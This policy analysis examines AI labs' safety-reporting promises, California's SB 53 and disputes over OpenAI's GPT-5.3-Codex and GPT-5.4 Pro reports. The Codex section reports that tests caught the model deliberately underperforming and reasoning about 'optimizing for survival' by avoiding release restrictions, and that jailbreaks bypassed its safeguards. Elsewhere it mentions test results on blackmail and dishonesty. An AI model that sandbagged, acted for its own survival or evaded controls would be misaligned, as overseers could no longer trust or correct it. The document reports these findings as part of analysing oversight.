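On the first point, Doshi explained that an experimental release is a limited one that lets Google collect feedback and improve the model before the production launch. This is a sensible way to develop software, but neither set of promises exempts it. The White House text covers "public releases", and a model open to all free users of a popular app is surely public. The preview label does little to help Google's case, because Google acknowledges in a footnote to the May card that the model it had called "Preview" in April was the experimental version of 25 March. In PauseAI UK's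 *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), addressed to Google DeepMind's chief executive, the parliamentarians asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it.

Google has a much better case on timing, because the companies never set a deadline. It said it would publish a fuller report "once per model family", when the final version was ready, and nothing in the promises plainly forbids this. What it published on 16 April is harder to defend, because it left out the results of dangerous-capability evaluations. The White House promise was for reports that include these evaluations, unless disclosing them would be irresponsible. Google disclosed its results 12 days later, so that exception can hardly explain the omission.

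The third argument is about outside testing. In August a Google spokesperson said that the company's models undergo safety checks "as part of our development process", including by UK AISI, and that Gemini 2.5 was "no exception". Google also told TIME that it had shared the model with outside experts, including Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. But Google gave UK AISI the model only after releasing it on 25 March, so the institute's work could have informed later versions but not the decision to release this one.

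The Seoul text did not oblige Google to go to UK AISI first. Companies agreed to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate", and Google's "home government" is the American one. They also agreed to explain "how, if at all", outsiders such as governments help assess their models, a promise a company could keep by saying that no government had been involved. Google didn't answer when Fortune asked in April whether the British or American institute had evaluated Gemini 2.5 Pro, and it mentioned outside testers in later model cards without naming them.

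PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* concludes that Google violated the spirit of its promise to assess risks before deployment and explicitly violated its promise to explain outsiders' involvement. The first conclusion seems fair with respect to public reporting, but it doesn't establish that Google skipped any test. The second is the strongest charge against Google, but it depends on reading the promise as requiring an explanation for each model, and the text can also be read as asking for a general account of how a company works with outsiders. The parliamentarians' other two demands were for a timetable for future safety reports and, for each release, the names of the outside testers and the dates of their tests. Meeting those demands would have removed much of this doubt.

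### GPT-4.1 and the edge of the frontier

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025, while Google was still facing questions about Gemini. OpenAI said it would not publish a safety report because GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model". The company's reasoning models, such as o3 and o4-mini, did better than GPT-4.1 on many benchmarks.

Benchmark results, some of them from a competitor, support OpenAI. In Google's May card, GPT-4.1 scores 66.3% on difficult science questions, against 83.3% for o3 and 84.0% for the March version of Gemini 2.5 Pro. On fixing real software bugs, GPT-4.1 scores 54.6%, o3 69.1% and Gemini 63.8%. OpenAI released o3 slightly after GPT-4.1, but Gemini was already available. If "current" in the White House promise means the day of release, that promise did not cover GPT-4.1. The model also fell outside the Seoul definition, which requires it to match the most advanced models.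 OpenAI therefore probably broke neither promise.

The case shows a weakness in the promises, because a model's rank is a poor measure of how dangerous it is. OpenAI advertised GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o. Its safety evaluation of GPT-4o had found some risks, all below the level it would have considered unsafe for release. Kahn and Nolan observed that nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether GPT-4.1 had crossed that level, since OpenAI did not plan to publish a report. As the frontier advances, increasingly capable models fall behind it and the promises no longer cover them, even if millions of people use them.

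OpenAI could reply that a model weaker than others already on sale adds little danger, and that a full report on every minor release would take testers away from the models that matter most. That is reasonable if the weaker model's safeguards are as good as those of the other models. But readers need at least a few test results to judge that, and a one-page comparison with GPT-4o would have answered much of the criticism.

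OpenAI was at least open about its decision. Readers knew that no report was coming and why, and could judge the reason for themselves.

### Grok 4

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 and promoted it as the most intelligent model in the world, so it could hardly argue, as OpenAI had, that its model was behind the frontier. Its Seoul promises clearly applied, but it published no safety report with the model. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised this publicly. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, responded that the company had run dangerous-capability evaluations, but the results were not public.

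On 29 August 2025, TIME reported that xAI had yet to release any safety report for Grok 4. But xAI's model card for Grok 4 is dated 20 August, six weeks after the model's release. TIME may have missed the card, or xAI may have put it online after that date. Either way, xAI did publish a card, so Grok 4's report was late, not missing.

The card is short but includes scores. It covers refusals of harmful requests, resistance to jailbreaks and prompt injections, deception, sycophancy, political bias, and knowledge that could help with biological, chemical or cyber attacks. In one unflattering result, Grok 4 had a dishonesty rate of 43% on MASK, a benchmark that measures whether a model will lie under pressure. That figure would have been useful to anyone choosing a model in July.

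xAI's delay was longer than Google's, which was 22 days for the first card and 34 for the dangerous-capability results. OpenAI had also taken 22 days to publish a report on Deep Research, a research tool it released in February 2025. But xAI's first card had more in it than Google's, so delay alone is a poor measure of how well a company reported. A rule that punished only lateness would encourage companies to publish a card with as little in it as Google's April card on the day of release.

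### Sanctions, and the promises in 2026

No government announced a penalty for any of these lapses. Google faced critical press coverage, the parliamentarians' letter and a protest that PauseAI planned for 30 June. OpenAI and xAI faced public criticism. The US Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, and it might in principle have treated a broken promise as deception. It brought no public case over these reports.

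Politics had also changed since the companies made their promises. By the time Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, the Trump administration had replaced the one that negotiated the White House commitments and had signalled a much lighter approach to regulation. In Britain, Peter Kyle said during the 2024 election campaign that he would "require" leading companies to share their safety tests. He later became the minister responsible for technology, but the government delayed its plans for regulation.

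It isn't clear how much of the 2023 promise is still in force. The companies said they intended it to last until regulations covering "substantially the same issues" took effect. A company could argue that SB 53 and the EU's rules have now replaced it, and a critic could answer that the White House didn't have a California state law in mind. The Seoul signatories allowed for change too, saying their approaches "may evolve" as long as they explained any changes publicly. The accord that six companies signed at the White House in September 2026 is also voluntary.

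Anthropic has made the most substantial new promise. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for managing catastrophic risk, took effect on 24 February 2026. It introduced two kinds of public document: Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set out planned safety work, and Risk Reports, which assess the risks from Anthropic's models together. A Risk Report isn't tied to a particular launch, so Anthropic is under less pressure to finish it by a release date and can consider the combined effect of several models and safeguards. But a new model may be released between reports, so readers still need a system card on the day of release. Anthropic published Risk Reports in February and August 2026.

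The same revision also weakened Anthropic's pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reported that the company would no longer do so if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic made the change openly, and a company may well conclude that pausing alone would only help less careful competitors. But Anthropic could just as easily drop its promise to publish Risk Reports. It had itself argued for a transparency law on the grounds that the law would stop companies from withdrawing their voluntary disclosures "as models become more powerful".

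## California's SB 53: what must be published and what may be left out

The California legislature justified SB 53 in its opening findings by saying that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient". Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The duties to publish are in section 22757.12 of the law, which AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces. A large developer that releases a frontier model and publishes its safety report weeks later, as Google and xAI did in 2025, now risks a fine. But the report it must publish on release day can be short, and the developer has a lot of control over its contents.

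### Which developers and which risks

A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a general-purpose model that will take more than 10^26 computing operations. Later training counts towards the total, so a model that took 8 × 10^25 operations to build and another 3 × 10^25 to refine exceeds the threshold. If the company and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, the company is a large frontier developer and has more duties.

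Most of the safety duties concern catastrophic risk. This means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model also has to do one of these things:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
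- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

Much of a typical system card falls outside this definition. SB 53 does not require a developer to publish how often its model flatters users, gives bad health advice or hides that its search tool is broken. Even a high rate of blackmail in a test would matter under the law only if the developer thought such behaviour could lead to harm on this scale.

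### The framework a large developer must write and follow

Suppose a company called Larch earned $2 billion last year and has begun training a frontier model, Larch 4. Larch must publish a frontier AI framework on its website describing its approach to ten topics, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the use of outside testers, the protection of unreleased models from theft, and the risks from using its models inside the company.

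Larch decides what to put under each heading. It could set its biological threshold at a model that gives a biology graduate meaningful help, or at one that enables someone with no training to make a pathogen alone. A model is much more likely to stay below the second threshold, and the law allows either. Larch also chooses the tests for whether the model has reached the threshold. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's September 2025 analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)*, describes the bill as setting no particular standards for these disclosures.

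Once Larch publishes the framework, it has to comply with it. If it promises that an outside laboratory will run a study with 100 novices before each release, the state's Attorney General can find out whether that happened. But almost any conversation with a biologist would fulfill a promise of "appropriate expert input". A specific promise is easier to break, so the law gives a cautious developer some reason to keep its framework vague.

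Larch can also change the framework, which it must review at least once a year. It must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. The wording seems to let Larch raise a threshold on 1 June, release a model on 5 June and publish the change on 1 July. Until then, readers would be comparing the model with the old threshold, though the ban on misleading statements would limit what Larch could say about its compliance.

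### From training to release day

In April, Larch finishes the main training run and its engineers start using Larch 4 to write code. Nobody outside the company has the model, so Larch doesn't have to publish a report on it. But it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it makes of catastrophic risk from this internal use. These summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that Larch proposes to the office in writing.

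The public will probably never see these summaries, because California's Public Records Act does not apply to them and the office must limit access to staff with a specific need to know. The office will publish an annual report with anonymous, combined information, but only on safety incidents. Some of this secrecy is reasonable, since a description of how a model might escape its developer's controls could help an attacker. But according to the committee's September analysis, the most serious risks may emerge well before a model's release, and outsiders learn least at that stage.

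In May, Larch gives the model to an outside firm for testing. This does not count as deployment, because the law excludes access given mainly for developing or evaluating the model. Without that exclusion, Larch would have to publish its report before the testers had finished.

In June, Larch offers "early access" to 200 paying businesses. This is almost certainly deployment, which means making the model available to a third party to use, modify, copy or combine with other software, even if it isn't open to everyone. Larch might argue that the main purpose is to collect feedback, much as Google argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro was an experimental release. That would be hard to defend for paying customers, and harder still for an app with hundreds of millions of users, but the law doesn't limit how many people can take part in an evaluation.

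Larch must therefore publish its transparency report by the first day of early access. Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must include seven items, none of which is a safety result: the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, and the model's release date, supported languages, kinds of output, intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. A start-up with an equally powerful model and revenue of $400 million could publish only these items.

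As a large developer, Larch must add summaries of four more things:

- the assessments of catastrophic risk it carried out under its framework;
- the results of those assessments;
- the extent to which outside evaluators were involved;
- the other steps it took to fulfil the framework's requirements for this model.

The developer can put the four required items in a system card. Suppose it writes: "We assessed Larch 4 for biological, chemical, cyber and loss-of-control risks. It reached none of our thresholds. One outside firm took part in the biological tests. Our safety board reviewed the results and approved the release." Those sentences touch on all four items. A court might find them too thin to count as summaries, but the law sets no minimum length and doesn't require scores, the number of attempts, error margins or the evaluator's name. The law only encourages developers to match or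 exceed the industry's best practices.

The system cards that OpenAI and Anthropic publish are far longer than this. The law may affect their release-day reports mainly by preventing either company from dropping them entirely. In its letter of support, which the committee reprinted, Anthropic said competition might lead a company to cut back.

### Summaries, redactions and updates

Larch only has to summarise assessments made under its framework. If a researcher runs an unplanned test in May and finds that the model is surprisingly good at designing toxins, Larch's duty to report the result may depend on how it wrote the framework. A framework that covers "all testing for biological risk" would include the result, but one that lists five specific tests might not.

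The rules on redaction are stricter. Larch may redact a published document where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must then describe the kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. It must also keep the full text for five years, so an investigator could later compare the two versions.

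But these rules apply only to redactions. If Larch writes four pages about a test and blacks out one of them, it must explain the gap. The rules don't require it to explain what it left out if it publishes a one-paragraph summary instead, and readers get no sign that anything is missing. A developer can therefore avoid awkward questions about redactions by writing less.

In August, Larch updates the model. Larch must publish a new transparency report only if the model is "substantially modified", and the law lets Larch decide whether it is. Larch must explain in its framework how it decides. It might, for example, count only updates that use more than a set amount of extra computing power. A round of training that uses little computing power but makes the model refuse far fewer requests would then not count. Outsiders could see from the framework that the rule was poor, but under SB 53 they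 couldn't make Larch change it.

### Misleading statements and the fine

The ban on false statements partly makes up for this freedom. Frontier developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they are following their frameworks.

The ban covers misleading statements as well as false ones, so it might apply to a report that is accurate but selective. If OpenAI had published only the lower of Astra's two attack rates from the UK AISI exercise as evidence that the model was safe, the Attorney General could have argued that the statement, though true, was misleading. The Attorney General could make the same argument against Larch if it writes that it found "no sign" of biological risk after its researcher's unplanned discovery.

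The law exempts a statement if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances, so a sincere but careless claim would not be protected. One commenter on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a plain-language guide to the law, guessed that it would be hard to prove in court that a company's statement fell outside this exemption. This seems right for broad judgements, such as whether a model is "unlikely" to help a terrorist. It would be easier to prove that a company had falsely claimed to have run a test.

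A large developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, if it:

- fails to publish or send a required document;
- makes a banned statement;
- fails to report an incident;
- breaks its own framework.

Under SB 53, only the Attorney General can sue a developer over noncompliance. Private parties cannot, although employees can sue over retaliation, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). A watchdog group such as the Midas Project can therefore complain to the state but can't take a developer to court under the law.

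A $1 million penalty is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company in this group, and trivial for the biggest developers. The law doesn't define how to count violations, so a long-running failure could cost more if a court treated it as several violations. The penalty clause doesn't cover frontier developers below the revenue threshold, even though they have duties under section 22757.12.

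Much of this enforcement depends on someone inside the company speaking up. SB 53 protects employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents when they report concerns to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people within the company. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or that it poses a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk. The law does not protect disclosures to journalists or cover contractors, who may include the outside testers best placed to notice an omission.

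### Which incidents developers have to report

Apart from its regular reports, a frontier developer must tell the Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The law defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

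- someone gains access to, alters or steals a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it responds) without permission, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

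Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm. If thieves copied Larch 4's weights but had not yet hurt anyone, the theft would not qualify, even though it might be an important warning. The fourth kind requires no harm, but the model must deceive its developer. A model that openly broke into another company's computers would not meet that part of the definition. OpenAI has since asked California to expand the law's safeguards, as Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports.

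The 15 days start when the developer "discovers" the incident. Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* warns company lawyers that the law does not define that word. An engineer might see something odd in a log weeks before managers agree on what it was. The reports are exempt from public-records requests.

### What legislators cut before passing the bill

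SB 53 grew out of SB 1047, a stricter bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 would have required independent audits and the ability to shut a model down completely, with fines of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or 30% for repeat offences. After the veto, Newsom asked experts for advice. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, recommended a "trust but verify" approach, and Senator Wiener rewrote SB 53 to follow it.

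The bill was much stronger in July 2025 than when Newsom signed it. The Assembly committee's July analysis, also titled *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), contains the amendments Wiener accepted that month.

| | July 2025 version | Law as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessments | The results, and why the evidence supports them | Summaries of the assessments and results |
| Outside testers | How long and how much access they had, whether they were independent, and any limits on what they could say | The extent of their involvement |
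| Decision to release | The reasoning, the process and the limitations of the assessments | No specific requirement |
| Risk from internal use | Published assessments | Confidential summaries for the state |
| A model reaching a danger threshold for the first time | The developer reports it to the state as an incident | No incident report |
| Independent audits | Every year from 2030 | None |
| Revenue above which the main duties apply | $100 million | $500 million |
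| Maximum fine | $10,000 to $10 million, depending on knowledge, danger and repetition | $1 million per violation |

Several of these cuts make selective reporting easier. The July text would have required a developer like OpenAI to publish, for example, that Apollo had only three days with Astra. OpenAI volunteered that, but the final law would let another company say no more than that an outside firm took part. The dropped requirement to discuss the assessments' limitations would have made it harder to present a weak test as a strong one.

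The audits would also have discouraged vague promises, because auditors would have checked whether a developer had substantially complied with its framework and noted where the framework was too unclear to tell. The committee delayed the requirement until 2030 because there were not yet enough qualified AI auditors, and legislators then dropped it. In September 2026 Newsom signed separate laws that set standards for organisations that evaluate AI and create a registry of them, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

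The final law lowered the maximum penalty for the most serious violations but raised it for honest mistakes. In the July version, the $10 million maximum applied only to repeated, knowing violations that created a material risk of death, serious injury or catastrophe. A company that published a report late by mistake, without creating such a risk, would have faced at most $10,000 and could have avoided a first fine by publishing within 30 days of a warning. The final law has no such grace period, and its $1 million maximum applies to late reports too, though courts are supposed to take severity into account.

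Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that legislators had weakened the bill after tech industry lobbying. The committee's September analysis attributed the changes to "opposition concerns". Some of the cuts may still have been sensible, since publishing internal-use assessments in full could expose security weaknesses. Disclosing that an evaluator had three days of access seems less likely to have put anyone in danger.

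### The case for the design

The most detailed defence of SB 53 is the report that Singer, Ziosi and colleagues wrote for the Carnegie Endowment in November 2026. They argue that AI changes so fast that an early rule may lock in a bad policy, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is supposed to ease this dilemma by producing evidence about the risks for legislators to use in writing later rules.

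There are good reasons to let developers choose their own tests. A law that named the two prompt-injection tests OpenAI has retired would already need an amendment. Developers can also test for dangers that no legislator has thought of. Because each framework is public, outsiders can compare developers' thresholds and ask why one company's is much higher than another's.

The approach also depends on somebody verifying what the companies publish. The case for it is weaker here, because the state receives reports and can sue, but the law doesn't require regular inspections or make developers volunteer their unredacted documents. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues accept that further measures should follow SB 53. They want California to build its capacity for evaluation, make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

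Some of the people behind this defence helped to design the approach or have since joined organisations that it affects. Singer also worked on the 2025 California report, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, another writer, co-led the expert group that produced it. Cuéllar now works at Anthropic, another writer works at the Office of Emergency Services, and an adviser works at OpenAI. Carnegie discloses these moves and notes that all three worked on the report before moving. These ties don't make the argument wrong, but they mean it isn't an independent assessment of the law.

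### Too weak, or too burdensome

*Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, calls the law a good first step but criticises it as a model for the whole country. The group's main complaint is that nobody systematically checks whether companies comply, so the state will depend on journalists, whistleblowers and its own suspicions. It quotes the California report's warning that "transparency alone is insufficient". It also points out that SB 53 does not require developers to reduce a catastrophic risk they discover in a model already in use.

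The group also argues that a company could comply by announcing that it does "essentially nothing" about these risks because it considers them unimportant. This may go too far, because the law defines a framework as documented protocols to manage, assess and mitigate catastrophic risks, and a page announcing that there are none would arguably not qualify. But a company could write weak protocols and follow them faithfully, and it would then be less likely to be fined than one that set demanding standards and occasionally missed them.

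In a joint letter, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations, CCIA and TechNet, objected to a $1 million fine for what might be a paperwork error and asked for at least 60 days to correct violations. This complaint has some merit, since legislators had removed the shorter grace period for minor violations. The groups also wanted more flexibility on the 15-day reporting deadline because a company may not know all the facts by then. The law partly addresses this by letting developers amend their reports.

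They also argued that the law should apply according to a model's risk rather than its developer's size. They cited the Chinese company DeepSeek as a small company that had built an influential and potentially risky model. This is a fair criticism of the revenue threshold, but fixing it would impose the duties on more companies, which would do little to reduce the burden.

Chamber of Progress, another industry group, said the detail required by the July version would expose trade secrets and help attackers exploit a model's weaknesses. Legislators replaced much of that detail with summaries. For a company that already publishes a long system card, the release-day report now probably adds little cost. Keeping records, reporting incidents and having lawyers review public statements will cost more, but still very little compared with training a frontier model.

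### New York's law and the threat of federal override

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is the closest comparison. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists New York, California and Illinois as the states that have enacted such laws, and the Illinois law includes an audit duty. The bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025 required less disclosure than SB 53 when a model was released, because it required a published safety protocol but no separate transparency report for each model. It was tougher in other respects. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, developers would have had 72 hours to report an incident, could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and would have faced fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations. Those were the terms before Governor Kathy Hochul signed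 the bill, and New York's procedure let her negotiate substantial changes before signing. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues say that SB 53 inspired New York's framework, which suggests that the two laws ended up more alike.

Federal law could override all of these state laws, and SB 53 provides that it does not apply to the extent that federal law pre-empts it. By early December 2026 Congress had passed no law overriding them. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws and cut off some broadband funding to states with "onerous" ones. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal rules can implicitly override conflicting state AI laws. As Broadband Breakfast's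 *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out, none of these executive actions is a statute. EPIC, a privacy group, argues that neither the president nor the commission can erase a state law on their own authority.

Political pressure has had more effect. In February 2026 the White House told the leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a state bill with the same computing and revenue thresholds as SB 53. The bill had passed a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

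The main proposal in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced on 23 July 2026. Their earlier draft would have overridden state laws for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported in June. The July bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which are also the central subjects of SB 53. It is not obvious from the phrase alone whether "new" would cover a law already in force.

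Trahan has since proposed making this a federal minimum that would leave more protective state laws in place. She released a summary on 19 November but not the full text (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). Her version has better prospects than it would have had a year earlier because Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress in the November elections (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

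The disagreement continued at a panel in Washington on 1 December. In *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, Keith (2026) quotes Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote the Utah bill, objecting to a three-year override because "three years is a lifetime in AI". Matt Schruers, the head of CCIA, wanted one national standard and warned that differing state rules would burden small businesses most. That concern applies much less to SB 53, whose main duties fall only on companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

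## Disputed reports under SB 53: GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-6 Astra

A watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 less than six weeks after the law took effect. Two more disputes over OpenAI's safety reports followed in 2026. All three depend heavily on documents OpenAI wrote, because the law makes large developers follow their own frameworks but lets them choose most of the contents. No regulator appears to have announced a finding on any of the disputes by early December 2026, so the claims that OpenAI broke the law remain allegations.

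### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

The first two disputes concern OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for handling its most dangerous models. The *Preparedness Framework* tracks three areas of ability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (speeding up AI research). Each area has two risk tiers: High, for models that significantly increase an existing danger, and Critical, for models that create a new kind of danger. In cybersecurity, a model is High if, for example, it can automate a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. It is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help.

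Before a release, OpenAI runs automated tests. A group of its leaders called the Safety Advisory Group then judges whether the model has reached a tier and whether the safeguards are good enough, and senior management makes the final decision. Some safeguards are meant to stop malicious users, and others to stop a misaligned model from causing harm on its own initiative. The argument over GPT-5.3-Codex is about the second kind.

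### GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, in February 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) covers hacking in detail. The model completed 12 of 15 simulated network attacks, compared with 8 for its predecessor, and was the first to pass OpenAI's thresholds on all three of its hacking tests. OpenAI wasn't certain that the model had reached High, but gave it that rating because it couldn't rule it out. OpenAI also published some embarrassing results, including six jailbreaks, found by testers in one exercise, that consistently got past an important part of the model's safeguards.

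The Midas Project complained that OpenAI did not appear to have put the required safeguards against misalignment in place. If so, OpenAI may have broken SB 53's rule that a large developer must follow its own framework, as Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported on 10 February. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. The disagreement is about two neighbouring entries in the row for High cybersecurity:

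| Wording of the framework | Stricter reading | OpenAI's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards: "Require safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment" | A High rating is enough to trigger this requirement | The requirement applies only if the model also has long-range autonomy |
| Danger: "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", a model that can bypass safeguards could undermine OpenAI's control of other risks | This describes one danger and adds no condition to the safeguards | This is the condition |

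Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. OpenAI wrote in the system card that it had "recently realized" its wording was ambiguous, and that it would clarify the intended meaning in future versions. It told Nolan that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown long-range autonomy in indirect tests, and that its experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this.

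Another part of the framework supports OpenAI's reading. It lists long-range autonomy among the abilities OpenAI is still studying and, in response, requires a "misalignment" safeguards report if a model is High in any tracked area. If this applied to models without long-range autonomy, every model rated High in biology would need a report, and OpenAI had already given several models that rating. But the framework's main table lists misalignment safeguards only under cybersecurity. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside analysis, also says that only the cyber category triggers them. OpenAI's reading avoids this conflict, so its claim that the wording is ambiguous has some basis.

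The stricter reading is still the more natural one for the cybersecurity row. OpenAI limited the requirement to large-scale internal deployment, and it could have added a limit for autonomy in the same place. The framework also lists a model's "lack of autonomous capability" as an argument OpenAI can make in its report on safeguards against misalignment. This suggests OpenAI meant to assess autonomy in that report, rather than use a lack of autonomy as a reason not to write one.

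The difference matters because a safeguards report must describe how a model could cause severe harm, how well each safeguard works and how much risk remains. OpenAI acknowledged that its internal monitoring of GPT-5.3-Codex would not have been adequate for such a report. That monitoring reviewed the model's actions after they happened, so it could detect harm but not prevent it.

Even OpenAI's reading requires a judgment about whether the model has long-range autonomy, and the evidence was mixed. OpenAI admitted that it had no robust tests for this and relied on indirect ones. It wrote that the model's performance in the simulated attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, saw the model keep making progress on difficult hacking tasks over tens of hours. But the model solved none of the multi-stage attacks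 in a separate test by Irregular, an outside security firm. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI couldn't prove a lack of autonomy, since an earlier, weaker model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks alone.

Some evidence also concerned whether the model would misbehave if it could. OpenAI said it had not seen a tendency to sabotage research or copy itself out of the company's systems. Apollo Research found low rates of covert deception, but in some tests the model deliberately gave worse answers, and in some cases it reasoned about "optimizing for survival" by avoiding restrictions on its release. Apollo also found that the model was very good at sabotage when told to commit it. These were short tests in a simple simulated setting, and they don't show that the model would sabotage real work.

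OpenAI treated similar kinds of uncertainty differently, which is the weakest part of its case. It couldn't rule out High cyber capability, so it applied the safeguards against misuse. It had no reliable way to rule out long-range autonomy either, but it went ahead without the safeguards against misalignment. A company could reasonably do this if it thought autonomy was much less likely, but the system card doesn't explain how indirect tests such as TerminalBench supported OpenAI's view that the model lacked long-range autonomy.

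OpenAI could have avoided the dispute by changing its framework before the release and explaining why, as SB 53 allows. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, criticised the company for calling the wording ambiguous instead of admitting that it hadn't followed its plan or updating the plan first. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because the law requires only that a company adopt a plan of its choice, follow it and be honest about it.

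SB 53's good-faith exemption covers statements, but failing to follow a framework is a separate violation, so good faith might help OpenAI less in court than it would in a dispute over a misleading statement. A judge would have to decide what the framework required, and might still treat an honest misreading as less severe when setting a fine. California's Attorney General would not confirm or deny an investigation. Fortune, which published Nolan's article, later revised the headline to make clear that OpenAI disputed the claim and moved the company's denial higher in the story.

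### GPT-5.4 Pro

On 5 March 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Pro, a more expensive product for people who wanted the best performance on difficult tasks. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) doesn't cover Pro. Two outside researchers complained online that Pro had no public safety results, even though it was probably the best system available for some dangerous kinds of work, including biological research. They had become interested in the Pro products after accidentally testing GPT-5.2 Pro instead of GPT-5.2 Thinking on a biology benchmark, at a cost of $6,000, and getting noticeably higher scores than they expected.

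The researchers soon corrected their post after a commenter pointed out that Pro was probably GPT-5.4 Thinking with extra software that produces several lines of reasoning and selects the best, rather than a separate model. OpenAI had also released Pro products without their own system cards since at least o3-pro, and other people had already complained about it. The researchers accepted both points but still recommended that outsiders test such products. They thought it highly unlikely that Pro posed a catastrophic risk and were mainly worried about the precedent. They also suspected that OpenAI had tested Pro less thoroughly than Thinking, but had no evidence of what it had done internally.

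OpenAI had explained its approach when it released earlier Pro products. It referred o3-pro users to the o3 system card because both products used the same underlying model. In its GPT-5 card, OpenAI said that the ordinary version's safety results were "strong proxies" for the Pro version's, so it had not repeated those tests. But it did run its biology tests on GPT-5 Pro, because the ordinary version was close to the High threshold and Pro's extra computing could raise the scores.

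Suppose a model solves a problem in 20% of single attempts. If it makes eight independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 83%. A product that always recognised a successful attempt would therefore score 83% with the same model. Real products will gain less, because they sometimes pick the wrong answer and a model often repeats its mistakes.

SB 53 requires a transparency report only for a new or substantially modified frontier model, and it defines a frontier model by the computing used to train it. Running a trained model several times and choosing among its answers involves no further training, so GPT-5.4 Pro was probably not a new model. It may still count as substantially modified, but the law lets the developer set the test for that. If OpenAI had trained Pro further, the case for a separate report would be stronger.

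Critics have a better argument based on OpenAI's own framework, which applies to "any significant change in the deployment conditions" of a model that makes the existing safety reports no longer reasonably applicable. The framework also says that OpenAI's tests are meant to use a model's most capable settings and the best available supporting software. If Pro was the most capable way to run GPT-5.4, results for the ordinary version alone could understate what a user could do with the model.

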